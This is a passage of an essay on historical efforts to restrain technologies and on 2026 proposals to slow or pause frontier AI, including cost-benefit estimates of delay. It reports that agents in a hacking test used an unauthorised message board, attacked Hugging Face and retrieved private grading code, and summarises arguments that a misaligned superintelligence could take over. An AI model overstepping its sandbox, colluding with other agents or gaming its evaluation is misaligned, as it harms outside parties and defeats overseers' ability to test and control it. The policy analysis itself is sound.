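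The Soviet Union joined the treaty and then greatly expanded its weapons programme, much of it inside a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. Its scientists used genetic engineering, so the restraint scientists showed at Asilomar was no guide to what secret laboratories would do. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, which the government blamed on bad meat. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the weapons programme had violated the treaty. Ken Alibek, who had helped run Biopreparat, later said that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too.

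In *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, Imperiale and Casadevall (2025) nevertheless consider the treaty a remarkable achievement. It has 188 members, and they know of no documented case in 50 years of one state attacking another with a biological agent. The treaty probably deserves only part of the credit, because germs are hard to aim and may infect the attacker's own people, and a country that wants to frighten its enemies can use other weapons.

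The absence of attacks is also less reassuring for AI. Stored anthrax does no harm until somebody releases it, but a misaligned superintelligence might be dangerous as soon as it was running. An AI treaty would therefore have to stop countries from building superintelligence, which the Biological Weapons Convention failed to do for biological weapons.

### Nuclear tests and the spread of the bomb

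In 1954 fallout from an American hydrogen bomb test landed on a Japanese fishing boat and made its crew ill. Public alarm about fallout grew, and in August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty. It banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect from outside the other's territory. Underground explosions were hard to tell from earthquakes, and the governments couldn't agree on inspections, so the treaty didn't ban underground tests.

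The three countries stopped testing in the atmosphere for good. But the superpowers then exploded more bombs underground than they had exploded before the treaty. France and China didn't sign, and tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980. So the treaty greatly reduced fallout but did little to slow the arms race. An AI agreement could fail in the same way if it limited only the largest training runs and companies moved their effort into research that was harder to see.

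The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which countries began signing in 1968, let five countries keep their nuclear weapons for the time being. The others agreed to do without them in return for help with nuclear power, and accepted international inspections. In 1963 President Kennedy had feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s. Nine countries have it today, including India, Pakistan and Israel, which never signed the treaty, and North Korea, which announced in 2003 that it was leaving.

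American protection made it easier for countries such as Japan and West Germany to do without nuclear weapons, and American pressure helped persuade South Korea and Taiwan to stop working on them. Fear of nuclear war also mattered. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, argues that governments accepted unprecedented inspections because they believed the risk was unacceptable. Kennedy reportedly thought the Cuban Missile Crisis had at least a one-in-three chance of leading to nuclear war, but no president has said anything similar about AI.

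### CFCs and the ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that CFCs, gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, would destroy high-altitude ozone, which protects people from ultraviolet light. In March 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention, which committed them to research but set no binding limits. Two months later, British scientists reported a large loss of ozone over Antarctica. Governments agreed on binding cuts in the Montreal Protocol of 1987 and later strengthened these into an almost complete ban.

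Poorer countries got more time and financial help, and members restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out. Chemical companies could sell replacements, so most lost little by complying. Cheating could also be detected from a distance. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions soon fell.

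The Montreal Protocol, which phased out CFCs, is probably the most successful agreement to hold back a technology, but it cost much less than stopping superintelligence would. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) puts the market for CFCs at about $10 billion, compared with $4 trillion for the shares of Nvidia alone. Sales and share values aren't directly comparable, and Scher's rough guess is that the AI industry is about thirty times as large as the CFC market was.

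The gradual approach may be easier to copy. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), MIRI proposes starting with transparency and working up to a full agreement, because arms control has usually developed this way. But thirteen years passed between Molina and Rowland's warning about the ozone layer and the Montreal Protocol, and countries may have less time to act on AI.

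### Edited babies and mirror life

Changes to the human germline, the cells that pass genes to the next generation, can affect all of a person's descendants. In 2015, the organisers of an international meeting said it would be irresponsible to make babies from edited embryos until scientists understood the risks and society broadly agreed. Many countries already prohibited this, but no global treaty did.

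In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos, hoping to make them resistant to HIV. Other scientists were appalled, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison in December 2019. China then made such experiments a specific crime, and other laboratories didn't rush to copy him.

Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, finds it notable that countries have hardly pursued human genetic modification, even though it might make them more competitive and they have no explicit agreement against it. But the temptation is still fairly weak. Parents can avoid many inherited diseases by screening embryos, and nobody knows how to edit an embryo to produce a much more intelligent adult. If somebody learned how, countries would find it much harder to hold back. He Jiankui's experiment also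 became public only because he wanted people to know about it.

Scientists have tried to act even earlier on mirror life. Many of life's molecules could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right glove, but living things generally use only one of them. A mirror bacterium would be made of the opposite forms. Human antibodies, antibiotics and the viruses that normally kill bacteria might not work against it, so it could spread through people, crops and wildlife. CNRS Le journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir* recounts that 38 scientists published a warning in *Science* in December 2024. One of them, Kate Adamala, had been trying to make a mirror cell and stopped.

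No group is known to be trying to make a mirror organism now, and experts think it would take 10 to 30 years (Ireland, 2026, *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*). Scientists first warned about mirror life in 1992, but the European Union, the United States and China all later funded projects, some as recently as 2019. The second warning therefore seems to have had much more effect than the first. Some scientists now want a ban or heavy restrictions (Cara, 2026, *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?*).

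The hard part is deciding what to restrict. Some researchers work on mirror versions of single molecules, which could make good medicines because they last longer in the body. Others are trying to build an ordinary cell from scratch. Neither group is making mirror life, but together their work could make it much easier. In March 2026 the UN's scientific advisory board warned that continued progress could allow a wider range of people to attempt mirror life. AI has the same problem, since research that makes a better coding assistant may also help to build superintelligence.

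### Do the surveys pick favourable cases?

Grace's 2022 essay lists many other valuable technologies that people have slowed down. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, for example, although the infection killed about 500,000 people a year. *Paths Untaken*, a 2022 Verfassungsblog essay by the researcher Matthijs Maas, adds cases such as radioactive "death dust", which the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union abandoned as a weapon.

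In *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, AI Impacts, a research group that Grace helped to found, studies three cases in more depth. The largest is geoengineering, or deliberately altering the climate. It might prevent $1–10 trillion of damage a year from global warming for a thousandth of that amount, but opposition from scientists and activists has blocked even small experiments. The other two are nuclear power and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers. Such trials might have brought covid vaccines forward by more than a month.

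AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* searches for cases in which somebody gave up a valuable technology, so it can't show how often people manage this. The three cases it has studied don't include the famous ones. *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists CFCs, human genetic engineering and various weapons as plausible cases that AI Impacts hasn't investigated.

Some of the examples may have little to do with caution. Maas says early electric cars lost out partly because petrol cars seemed more masculine, but bad batteries are at least as good an explanation. In the early 1990s the American military research agency DARPA cancelled a programme to build "machines that think" so that it could spend the money on more practical computing. Maas has collected about 160 candidate cases and says many need much more analysis. AI Impacts has a similar doubt about its own cases.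 Geoengineering might be worth trillions to the world, but no company would receive most of that money, so perhaps nobody was strongly tempted to pursue it.

The surveys are still good evidence against the claim that somebody always builds any technology that is possible and useful, since a few exceptions are enough to refute it. Maas also points out a bias in the other direction, because people remember the weapons that countries built and forget those they didn't. Transformer's *History suggests the AI backlash will fail* may have the same bias, since its examples of past alarm are about newspapers, radio and television, which all succeeded. Those fears also differed from fears about AI, as few people worried that radio would kill everyone.

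Historians have tried to count every nuclear weapons programme, so we don't have to rely on a list of favourable examples. Maas counts 31 to 38 programmes that countries undertook or considered. Ten countries have built a bomb, including South Africa, which later dismantled its weapons, so about 70% of the programmes ended without one.

That is a much better record than most people would have predicted in 1946, but it might not be good enough for superintelligence. AI Impacts notes that two nuclear power stations are roughly twice as risky as one, whereas a single powerful AI might endanger the whole world. If ten developers each had an independent 70% chance of holding back, the chance that all ten would hold back would be less than 3%. An agreement could improve these odds a lot, because each developer would be more likely to hold back if the others did.

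### Comparing the cases

The entries in this table are rough judgements. The value given up is the value to those who held back, which may differ from the value to the world.

| Case | Value given up | Who could do it? | Could others detect it? | Substitutes | When did people recognise the danger? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | A few months of research | Many laboratories | Only if scientists published | The same work later, with precautions | Before any harm, and there was little danger |
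| Biological weapons | Small for most armies | Many countries | Very hard | Other weapons | By 1925, when a treaty banned their use in war |
| Nuclear tests in the atmosphere | Small | Four countries in 1963 | Easy | Underground tests | After fallout had spread |
| Spread of nuclear weapons | Large for some countries | Dozens of countries | Fairly easy with inspections | Protection by an ally | After Hiroshima |
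| CFCs | Moderate | Chemical companies in many countries | Easy, by sampling the air | Other chemicals | In 1974, though binding international cuts came only after a large ozone loss |
| Human germline editing | Small so far | Many laboratories | Hard until somebody announces it | Embryo screening | Before it was tried |
| Mirror life | Small so far | Nobody yet | Hard | Mirror molecules that can't reproduce | Before it exists |
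| Superintelligence | Possibly enormous | Nobody yet, but several companies are trying | Data centres are easy to see, research isn't | Existing AI, for some purposes | Before it exists, though weaker AI has caused incidents |

*Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* (Nield, 2026) reported in November that scientists may now have a way to detect mirror organisms. Detection could help if one escaped, but it wouldn't necessarily reveal a secret laboratory trying to make one.

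Whether countries can hold back a technology seems to depend less on how many actors could make it than on whether substitutes exist and cheating can be detected. Companies in many countries could make CFCs, but the ban worked anyway. Countries could give up CFCs and still have refrigerators, just as they could give up nuclear tests in the atmosphere and still develop their bombs. Cheating on the biological weapons ban was hard to detect, and a determined government cheated on an enormous scale.

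When people acted before any harm, they generally gave up little. The agreements that required larger sacrifices, on CFCs and the spread of nuclear weapons, came after people had seen a hole in the ozone layer or a destroyed city. None of these cases shows companies responding to a danger that hadn't appeared yet by giving up something they expected to make them very rich. Geoengineering comes closest in the size of the benefit, but nobody was about to gain that benefit.

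### Restraint that lasted and restraint that only delayed

The recombinant DNA moratorium was meant to delay a technology, and it worked well because scientists used the time to agree on precautions. The ban on CFCs has lasted because few companies had any reason to switch back once their factories were using other chemicals. It is too early to say whether the restraint on mirror life will be temporary or lasting. The restraint on germline editing could be either, since some current opponents of the technology would accept it if it became safe.

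Military agreements often last only while they suit the strongest members. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their defences against long-range missiles. The United States withdrew thirty years later to protect itself from other countries and terrorists. Japan also gave notice that it would leave the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the size of warships. Finke looked at eight international agreements, or groups of related ones, and found that none specified how members would know that the danger had passed and the whole agreement could end. Their exit terms mostly dealt with members who wanted to leave early.

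Stopping a technology before anyone has it may be easier than stopping it from spreading. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* explains that inventors need money, skilled people and the prospect of profit, whereas imitators already know the technology works and can copy the design. This is a reason to act before anybody builds superintelligence. But AI companies can approach it through a series of profitable products, which makes it less clear when to stop. The stopping point is clearer for germline editing, because a doctor either implants an edited embryo or doesn't.

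In 2022 Maas acknowledged that AI lacked several features that had helped people give up technologies in the past. Those technologies often took years to develop without earning anything, or belonged to a single institution that could cancel them, whereas AI companies already earn a great deal and no single institution could cancel the work. Public aversion had also helped, and aversion to AI may now be growing. Finke cites surveys suggesting that people in the United States and Britain might support limits.

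AI does have some of the other helpful features. The specialised chips used for training are easier to count than bacteria. It is also no longer rare for AI researchers to lead efforts to reduce the risks of AI, as the biologists at Asilomar did for their own field. Grace wrote in 2015 that it was rare, but several company leaders have since called for a slower pace. Existing models can also provide some of the benefits people want from superintelligence, so stopping short of it wouldn't mean giving up all of them.

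The danger that superintelligence poses to its own builders could do the most to encourage restraint. Grace compares a misaligned superintelligence to a machine that sprays filth in its user's eyes, which people would avoid building even without a treaty. But the danger will deter developers only if they believe their own system would be misaligned, and many expect theirs to be aligned.

Even a successful agreement on AI would get harder to keep, because developers need less compute each year to reach the same performance, whereas a refrigerator factory doesn't need fewer CFCs each year. If the compute requirement keeps halving every eight months, as it has in the past, it will fall to a sixty-fourth in four years. A fixed limit on compute would therefore delay superintelligence without preventing it. To last, the agreement would have to keep lowering the limit or restrict research that reduces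 the compute needed for training.

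## What would a slowdown buy, and what would it cost?

A limit that only delays superintelligence could still be worth having if people used the time well. Campaigners have asked for delays of six months to several decades, and the drawbacks vary just as widely.

### From a six-month pause to a prohibition

On 22 March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The signatories asked all AI labs to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, though work on less powerful systems could continue. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every key developer, with governments imposing a moratorium if the labs didn't act quickly. During the pause, labs and outside experts would write shared safety rules, which independent experts would audit. The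 rules would have to ensure that any system following them was safe "beyond a reasonable doubt".

None of the leading labs agreed to pause. Elon Musk signed the letter and started his own AI company the same year. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, didn't sign because he thought its demands were too weak. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, but it included no call for a slowdown.

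The *Statement on Superintelligence* of October 2025 calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is both broad scientific consensus that it will be done "safely and controllably" and strong public support. ControlAI's founder Miotti (2026) points out in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* that the signatories include Susan Rice, Steve Bannon and Admiral Mike Mullen, who rarely agree about much else.

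The 2023 letter would have stopped all training of models beyond GPT-4, which already existed, but possibly for only six months. The 2025 statement has no end date, but it would let companies go far beyond GPT-4 as long as they stopped short of superintelligence. That limit is harder to apply, because a developer could sincerely believe that its next model wouldn't be superintelligent, and the statement doesn't specify how many scientists make a consensus.

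### What would people do with the time?

Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because nobody had a good answer to what it would achieve. Models then couldn't act coherently in the world and weren't capable of much deception or hacking. Slowing down to study their alignment would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Today's models misbehave in interesting ways, and he calls them "an almost endless gold mine of insight", so he expects an extra year or two to be far more useful now.

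This is a good reply to anyone who wanted the 2023 pause for alignment experiments. It is weaker against the signatories' proposal to develop safety rules and audits, because neither requires a deceptive model to study. Companies could have admitted embedded evaluators in 2023, for example, and would now have three years' experience working with them.

Some proposals tie the length of the delay to results. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), suggests a way for companies to measure progress so that they can agree on limits. Anthropic's chief scientist, Kaplan (2026), explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that each company would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its AI well enough. The slowdown would last as long as the safety work did, though somebody would have to judge when that work was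 good enough.

MIRI would use a much longer halt to strengthen international cooperation, protect critical infrastructure and learn how to design superhuman minds safely. If designing them safely requires a new science rather than fixes to current methods, an extra year or two won't be nearly enough.

### Has progress sped up?

Amodei wants to slow down partly because he thinks AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because it helps build its successors. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) and concluded that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, as Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The true figure could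 be from 1.3 to 3 times, and METR thought AI probably caused most of the increase.

Outsiders can't fully check the estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. In a separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that its July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

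If AI keeps making AI research faster, much larger increases could follow the doubling. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates that superintelligence would arrive within a year if the acceleration compounded, though she calls this a naive extrapolation. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), the blogger nostalgebraist doubts that it is compounding. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it began training models to reason at length, and then stayed at the new speed. Anthropic's doubled in late 2025. If Anthropic was getting the same benefit later, there is less reason to expect another doubling. This explanation fits METR's finding of a speed-up of only 1.4 times when it included models from all developers, as reported in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

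OpenAI's data show a much bigger change. During pretraining, a model learns to predict text, and its "loss" measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. OpenAI published the loss of 13 models on a sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that this loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and then about seven times as fast, by about 0.156 a year.

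This doesn't mean that AI is improving seven times as fast. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses although OpenAI released them almost three years apart (Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, 2026). Most of OpenAI's progress in those years came from later stages of training, which the measure leaves out. GPT-4o and o3 also had about the same loss, but their capability scores were 127 and 149 (Lorica, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, 2026). METR has since noted that two broader indices of capability don't show the sudden change (Techkoll, *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, 2026).

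OpenAI may also have been catching up. The forum user gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that when it solved the problem, it could apply two years of ordinary research and a stock of extra compute all at once. That would explain the sharp bend even if AI had helped little.

Tests of how long a task AI can complete also show a speed-up. According to *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, the length used to double about every seven months and had begun to double about every three and a half. But *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations from such tests with what OpenAI and Google report about their own research. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated tasks were 33 times as long as those AI could do at OpenAI, and 41 times as long as those it could do at Google. Real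 work is messier than a test. METR's researchers concluded that abilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly but getting harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026).

Progress has probably sped up, but by much less than seven times, and nobody knows whether it will keep speeding up. Even a doubling matters a lot for pacing. If METR is right that Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed, halving that speed would only return the company to its pace of 2024 and 2025.

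### What does a year's delay cost?

About 170,000 people die every day, as Bostrom (2026) notes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. That is about 62 million a year, or 0.75% of the 8.2 billion people alive. Suppose a safe superintelligence would prevent all these deaths and an unsafe one would kill everybody. Then 0.75% of living people would die during each year of delay, while each percentage point of risk would add expected deaths equal to 1% of living people. So a year's delay would save lives on average if it cut the risk of catastrophe by more than about 0.75 percentage points.

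The exact threshold is a little lower. Let *d* be the share of people who die during the year, p₀ the risk of launching now and p₁ the risk of launching a year later. On average, a share 1 − p₀ of people survive if the launch happens now, and (1 − *d*)(1 − p₁) if it happens in a year. Waiting is better when

p₀ − p₁ > *d*(1 − p₁).

If the risk is 20% and a year of safety work would remove a tenth of it, a year's delay cuts the risk by 2 percentage points. The delay needs to cut it by only about 0.6 points to break even on lives, so it would save more than three times as many as it loses. If the risk is 2%, removing a tenth cuts it by only 0.2 points, and the delay would lose more lives than it saves. So people who agree about the value of life and the usefulness of safety research can still disagree about a delay because they estimate the risk differently.

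The 0.75% figure is probably too high an estimate of the deaths, because superintelligence wouldn't prevent every death and weaker AI could prevent some of them during the delay. But a delay would also leave people ill or poor for another year, and leave the world without superintelligence to help against other dangers, such as engineered diseases.

### Bostrom's two answers

The calculation is very different if people who haven't been born yet count too. In "Astronomical Waste" (2003), Bostrom argued that a civilisation that spread to other galaxies could support so many people that every second of delay loses an enormous number of possible lives. But he concluded that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than speed, because such a civilisation could last for billions of years. Ten million years is 1% of a billion, so it would be worth waiting more than ten million years to reduce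 the risk by one percentage point. By this standard, a year's delay has to cut the risk by only about a ten-millionth of a percentage point.

In his 2026 paper, Bostrom considers only the interests of people now alive. He compares superintelligence to risky heart surgery for a patient who will otherwise die. In one example, people have 40 years left on average, and superintelligence would raise that to 1,400 by keeping everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. Launching it immediately would then give them longer lives on average than never launching it, as long as the risk of it killing everyone is below 97%. If it added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

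But few people have to choose between launching now and never launching. The table shows how long *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* recommends waiting, if each year of life counts equally.

| How much of the remaining risk safety work removes each year | Risk now 5% | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% | Risk now 80% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | No wait | No wait | No wait | 14.3 years |
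| 10% | No wait | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The waits are longest when the risk is high and safety work progresses slowly but steadily enough to matter. If safety work progresses very quickly, a short wait is enough, and if it barely progresses, waiting is mostly pointless.

These numbers depend heavily on the simplifying assumption that everyone has the same 2.5% chance of dying each year, which gives people 40 years to live on average. Only about 0.75% of people actually die each year, because most are young enough to survive a short delay. The model therefore makes a short delay look more than three times as deadly as it is. If the risk starts at 20% and safety work removes a tenth of it each year, the best wait under Bostrom's formula is eight months, with a launch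 at a risk of about 19%. With a death rate of 0.75%, it is about eleven years, with a launch at a risk of about 6%. The best wait would be somewhat shorter than eleven years, since the people alive today will die at a higher rate as they get older, but it would still be years rather than months.

Bostrom thinks a pause would help most just after AGI exists, because he expects safety work to go fastest when researchers can study the real system and use it to help them. He therefore recommends being "swift to harbor, slow to berth": developers should reach AGI quickly, then pause for a few months or years before deploying it fully.

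This plan requires developers to stop just when they are closest to the prize, and Bostrom himself says the leading developer is at most a few months ahead. It also assumes that the danger comes at deployment, but OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, so a pause before deployment might begin too late.

His two papers count different people, so they don't contradict each other. He says the newer one doesn't by itself support any particular policy, and that he left the interests of future generations for later work. He also notes that the old and the sick have more reason to want an early launch than the young and healthy. Most people care about their own lives, their grandchildren and humanity's survival. Anyone who gives future generations much weight should accept longer delays than those in the table, provided the delays reduce the risk.

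### The case for a halt

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, make the best-known case for a halt in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that engineers grow an AI by adjusting billions of numbers until it behaves well in training, rather than writing its goals directly. Good behaviour in training doesn't show what goals the system would pursue if it had more options. Evolution gave humans a taste for sugar because sugar provides energy, and humans then invented sweeteners that provide none. A superintelligence with similarly unexpected goals would have uses for the land, energy and materials that people need to live, and could take them.

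They also think developers would get only one real attempt. Engineers usually learn from failures, but nobody would be left to learn from a failure here. Tests on systems too weak to take over might not show how a system would behave once it could.

They therefore want an international ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure it needs, and research into better algorithms. They don't propose an end date, although Bostrom notes that they seem to want superintelligence eventually. They suggest first using genetic engineering to produce people clever enough to build it safely, which would take decades. Miotti adds that a ban has to come soon, because he fears that within a few years better chips and algorithms could make the necessary resources too small to monitor.

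Yudkowsky and Soares are most convincing when they argue that developers would have no chance to practice. Nobody has explained how to test whether a system would seize power if it could, without risking that it does. Their near-certainty of extinction is harder to defend, because developers might learn enough from a series of systems, each slightly more capable than the last, and a superintelligence with the wrong goals wouldn't necessarily kill everyone.

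But a halt can be justified even if catastrophe isn't nearly certain. A twenty-year halt would lead to the deaths of at least 15% of the people now alive, on the same generous assumption about what superintelligence could prevent. If the halt cut the risk from 50% to 10%, it would still save far more of them than that. If the risk is only 10% to begin with, saving people alive today can't justify a twenty-year halt, however well researchers use the time. Its supporters would have to appeal to the interests of future generations or to the hope that the halt could end sooner.

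### How a slowdown could go wrong

A pause in training could lead to a sudden jump afterwards, because chip makers and researchers would keep working. At the past rate of improvement in methods, a developer that resumed after four years could get 64 times as much out of the same chips. Society would have had no chance to adapt to the systems in between. OpenAI's sharp improvement in 2026 may be a small example of this, if gw's explanation is right.

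Supporters of a halt can answer that it should also cover chips and research, as MIRI's draft treaty does, or that governments could lift the limits gradually. This would work in principle, but research is much harder to monitor than a data centre. Pacing reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. As Lorica reports, Anthropic has pointed out that companies with a limit on pretraining could use the time to find better training methods, or rely more on reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards successful behaviour and has alignment problems of its own.

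A company that slowed down alone could also let less cautious developers take the lead. Bostrom still finds this kind of pause relatively attractive, because it needs no new authority and ends automatically when a competitor catches up. A national moratorium could last longer, but if it exempted military work, AI development might move into secret programmes with less outside scrutiny. These are good reasons to slow down together if possible, and to expect only modest results from one company acting alone.

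Opponents also fear that a temporary restriction would become permanent. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who means to get into cold water but keeps deciding to wait a little longer. If the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, they may always prefer to wait. The conditions in the *Statement on Superintelligence* could make this more likely, since a few determined scientists could deny there was a consensus.

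If future generations count, a ban that lasted forever could be almost as bad as extinction, because it would lose most of the same future. But a ban, unlike extinction, is reversible, because a later government could repeal it. A ban would also be hard to enforce for centuries if the compute needed to build superintelligence kept falling. It seems more likely to hold back law-abiding countries for a few decades and then fail to stop somebody else, so its supporters need a plan for how it should end.

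The last objection is that safety researchers need frontier models to work on. Amodei's argument about bacteria implies this, and Bostrom expects the most useful work to be possible only once AGI exists. But if training halted, researchers would still have the existing models, which they are far from understanding. Miotti cites Amodei's own estimate that people understand about 3% of what happens inside AI models. For the first few years of a halt, researchers would probably need time and good ideas more than new models. The objection would become stronger over time, and it is a serious problem for a halt lasting decades.

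Calling for a pause too early might also make people less willing to pause later, because the warnings would look foolish when nothing terrible happened. Bostrom lists this risk, but the 2023 letter doesn't seem to have had that effect. Three years later, several of the companies that ignored it were asking for a slower pace themselves.

### What if the danger is small?

Some experts think all of this greatly exaggerates what AI will do. In "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change the world over decades, as electricity did. Companies have to reorganise their work around a new technology, and they are slow to trust it with anything dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather make society more resilient to accidents and misuse than restrict who can build AI, partly because restrictions concentrate power.

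Naam's figures give them some support, since AI does much less in practice than the tests suggest. AI's recent results in mathematics are evidence against any view that assumes AI is near its limits. But proving a theorem doesn't require factories, patients or permission, so those results are weaker evidence about how quickly AI can change other fields.

If the sceptics are right, a halt would give up useful products to prevent a disaster that wasn't coming. But a year's delay would also lead to far fewer than the 62 million deaths calculated above, because hospitals, regulators and clinical trials would hold back new cures even if a more capable AI arrived sooner. The case for hurrying is strongest for someone who expects superintelligence to transform medicine almost at once and to be safe. People who expect such rapid change usually have more trouble being confident of safety, because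 a system that could do so much good so quickly could do as much harm before anyone had time to stop it.

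## Can AI companies slow down together without a treaty?

AI companies can train their models more slowly without a treaty. One company can publicly take a precaution that slows its training, its rivals can copy it, and outside evaluators can check that they all follow it. Anthropic and OpenAI began trying this in the autumn of 2026. Both had made promises about what they would do if the race became dangerous.

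### Two older promises

Under its 2018 Charter, OpenAI would stop competing with a safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to building AGI first, and would start helping it. A typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". OpenAI planned to settle the details case by case.

OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival was careful enough to deserve help, and its investors would presumably object if it stopped competing. OpenAI and Anthropic are still competing, though both now say that AI is helping to build its successors.

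In its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, Anthropic promised that if its models' dangerous abilities got ahead of its safety measures, it would stop training more capable models until the measures caught up, whatever its competitors did. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy and dropped this promise. It argued that if careful developers stopped and others carried on, the least careful ones would set the pace. The new version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

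A conditional promise is easier to make. Lawfare quotes a market-leading company that expects to slow down or temporarily pause if other frontier developers verifiably do so. The company gives up nothing as long as another developer keeps racing. If every company made the same promise, each might wait for another to slow down first.

### The attack on Hugging Face and the call for pacing

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well they could hack. METR's investigation in August found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seem to have been looking mainly for information about how OpenAI scored the test, rather than the answers. OpenAI's account, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI #195*, describes five agents that built on the others' work to run commands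 on OpenAI's research computers and retrieve private grading code.

According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman said this was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and that it forced OpenAI to pause its model training. He later said on a podcast that companies might have to pace AI development to give society time to prepare. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, compared the coming acceleration to a runaway nuclear chain reaction.

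Gao was among the employees who signed the *Pacing the Frontier* statement that month. By 28 July it had 1,134 signatures, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The signatories said that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to pace the whole frontier deliberately (Fortune, 2026), so they were asking for the means to slow down later.

Amodei, who had signed too, asked for more in his essay of 12 September. Amodei proposed three steps, which companies and governments could take in any order:

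1. Every frontier company gives embedded evaluators continuing access. They check whether it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help to assess how it trains its models as well as the finished models.
2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Governments would have to help, because some of this is legally difficult.
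3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators immediately, without waiting for anybody else. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman agreed the same day that "we need to pace the frontier" and said OpenAI would match the commitment. Musk posted "Dario is right." Hassabis, who had said in January that he would probably support a pause if everyone else paused, also endorsed a slower pace. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026), Altman acknowledged that the shift towards safety would have downsides, but thought them worth accepting to maintain confidence in American companies.

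David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, replied that the companies were free to slow down. He was right that no law makes OpenAI or Anthropic train its next model on schedule, but Amodei was asking for help with a joint slowdown. A company that slowed down alone would give up part of its lead without knowing whether the others would follow, and an agreement to slow down together might be illegal.

The government had also been slowing the companies down. Fortune reports that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. These measures kept the models from customers but didn't stop the companies from using them to build better ones.

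### The White House Accord

On 29 September Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino lists the signatories as Amodei, Musk, Zuckerberg, Google's Sundar Pichai, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. Under the accord, companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of controls:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, and keep it from hacking into systems in unintended ways.
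2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator also assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board hears from everyone above and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

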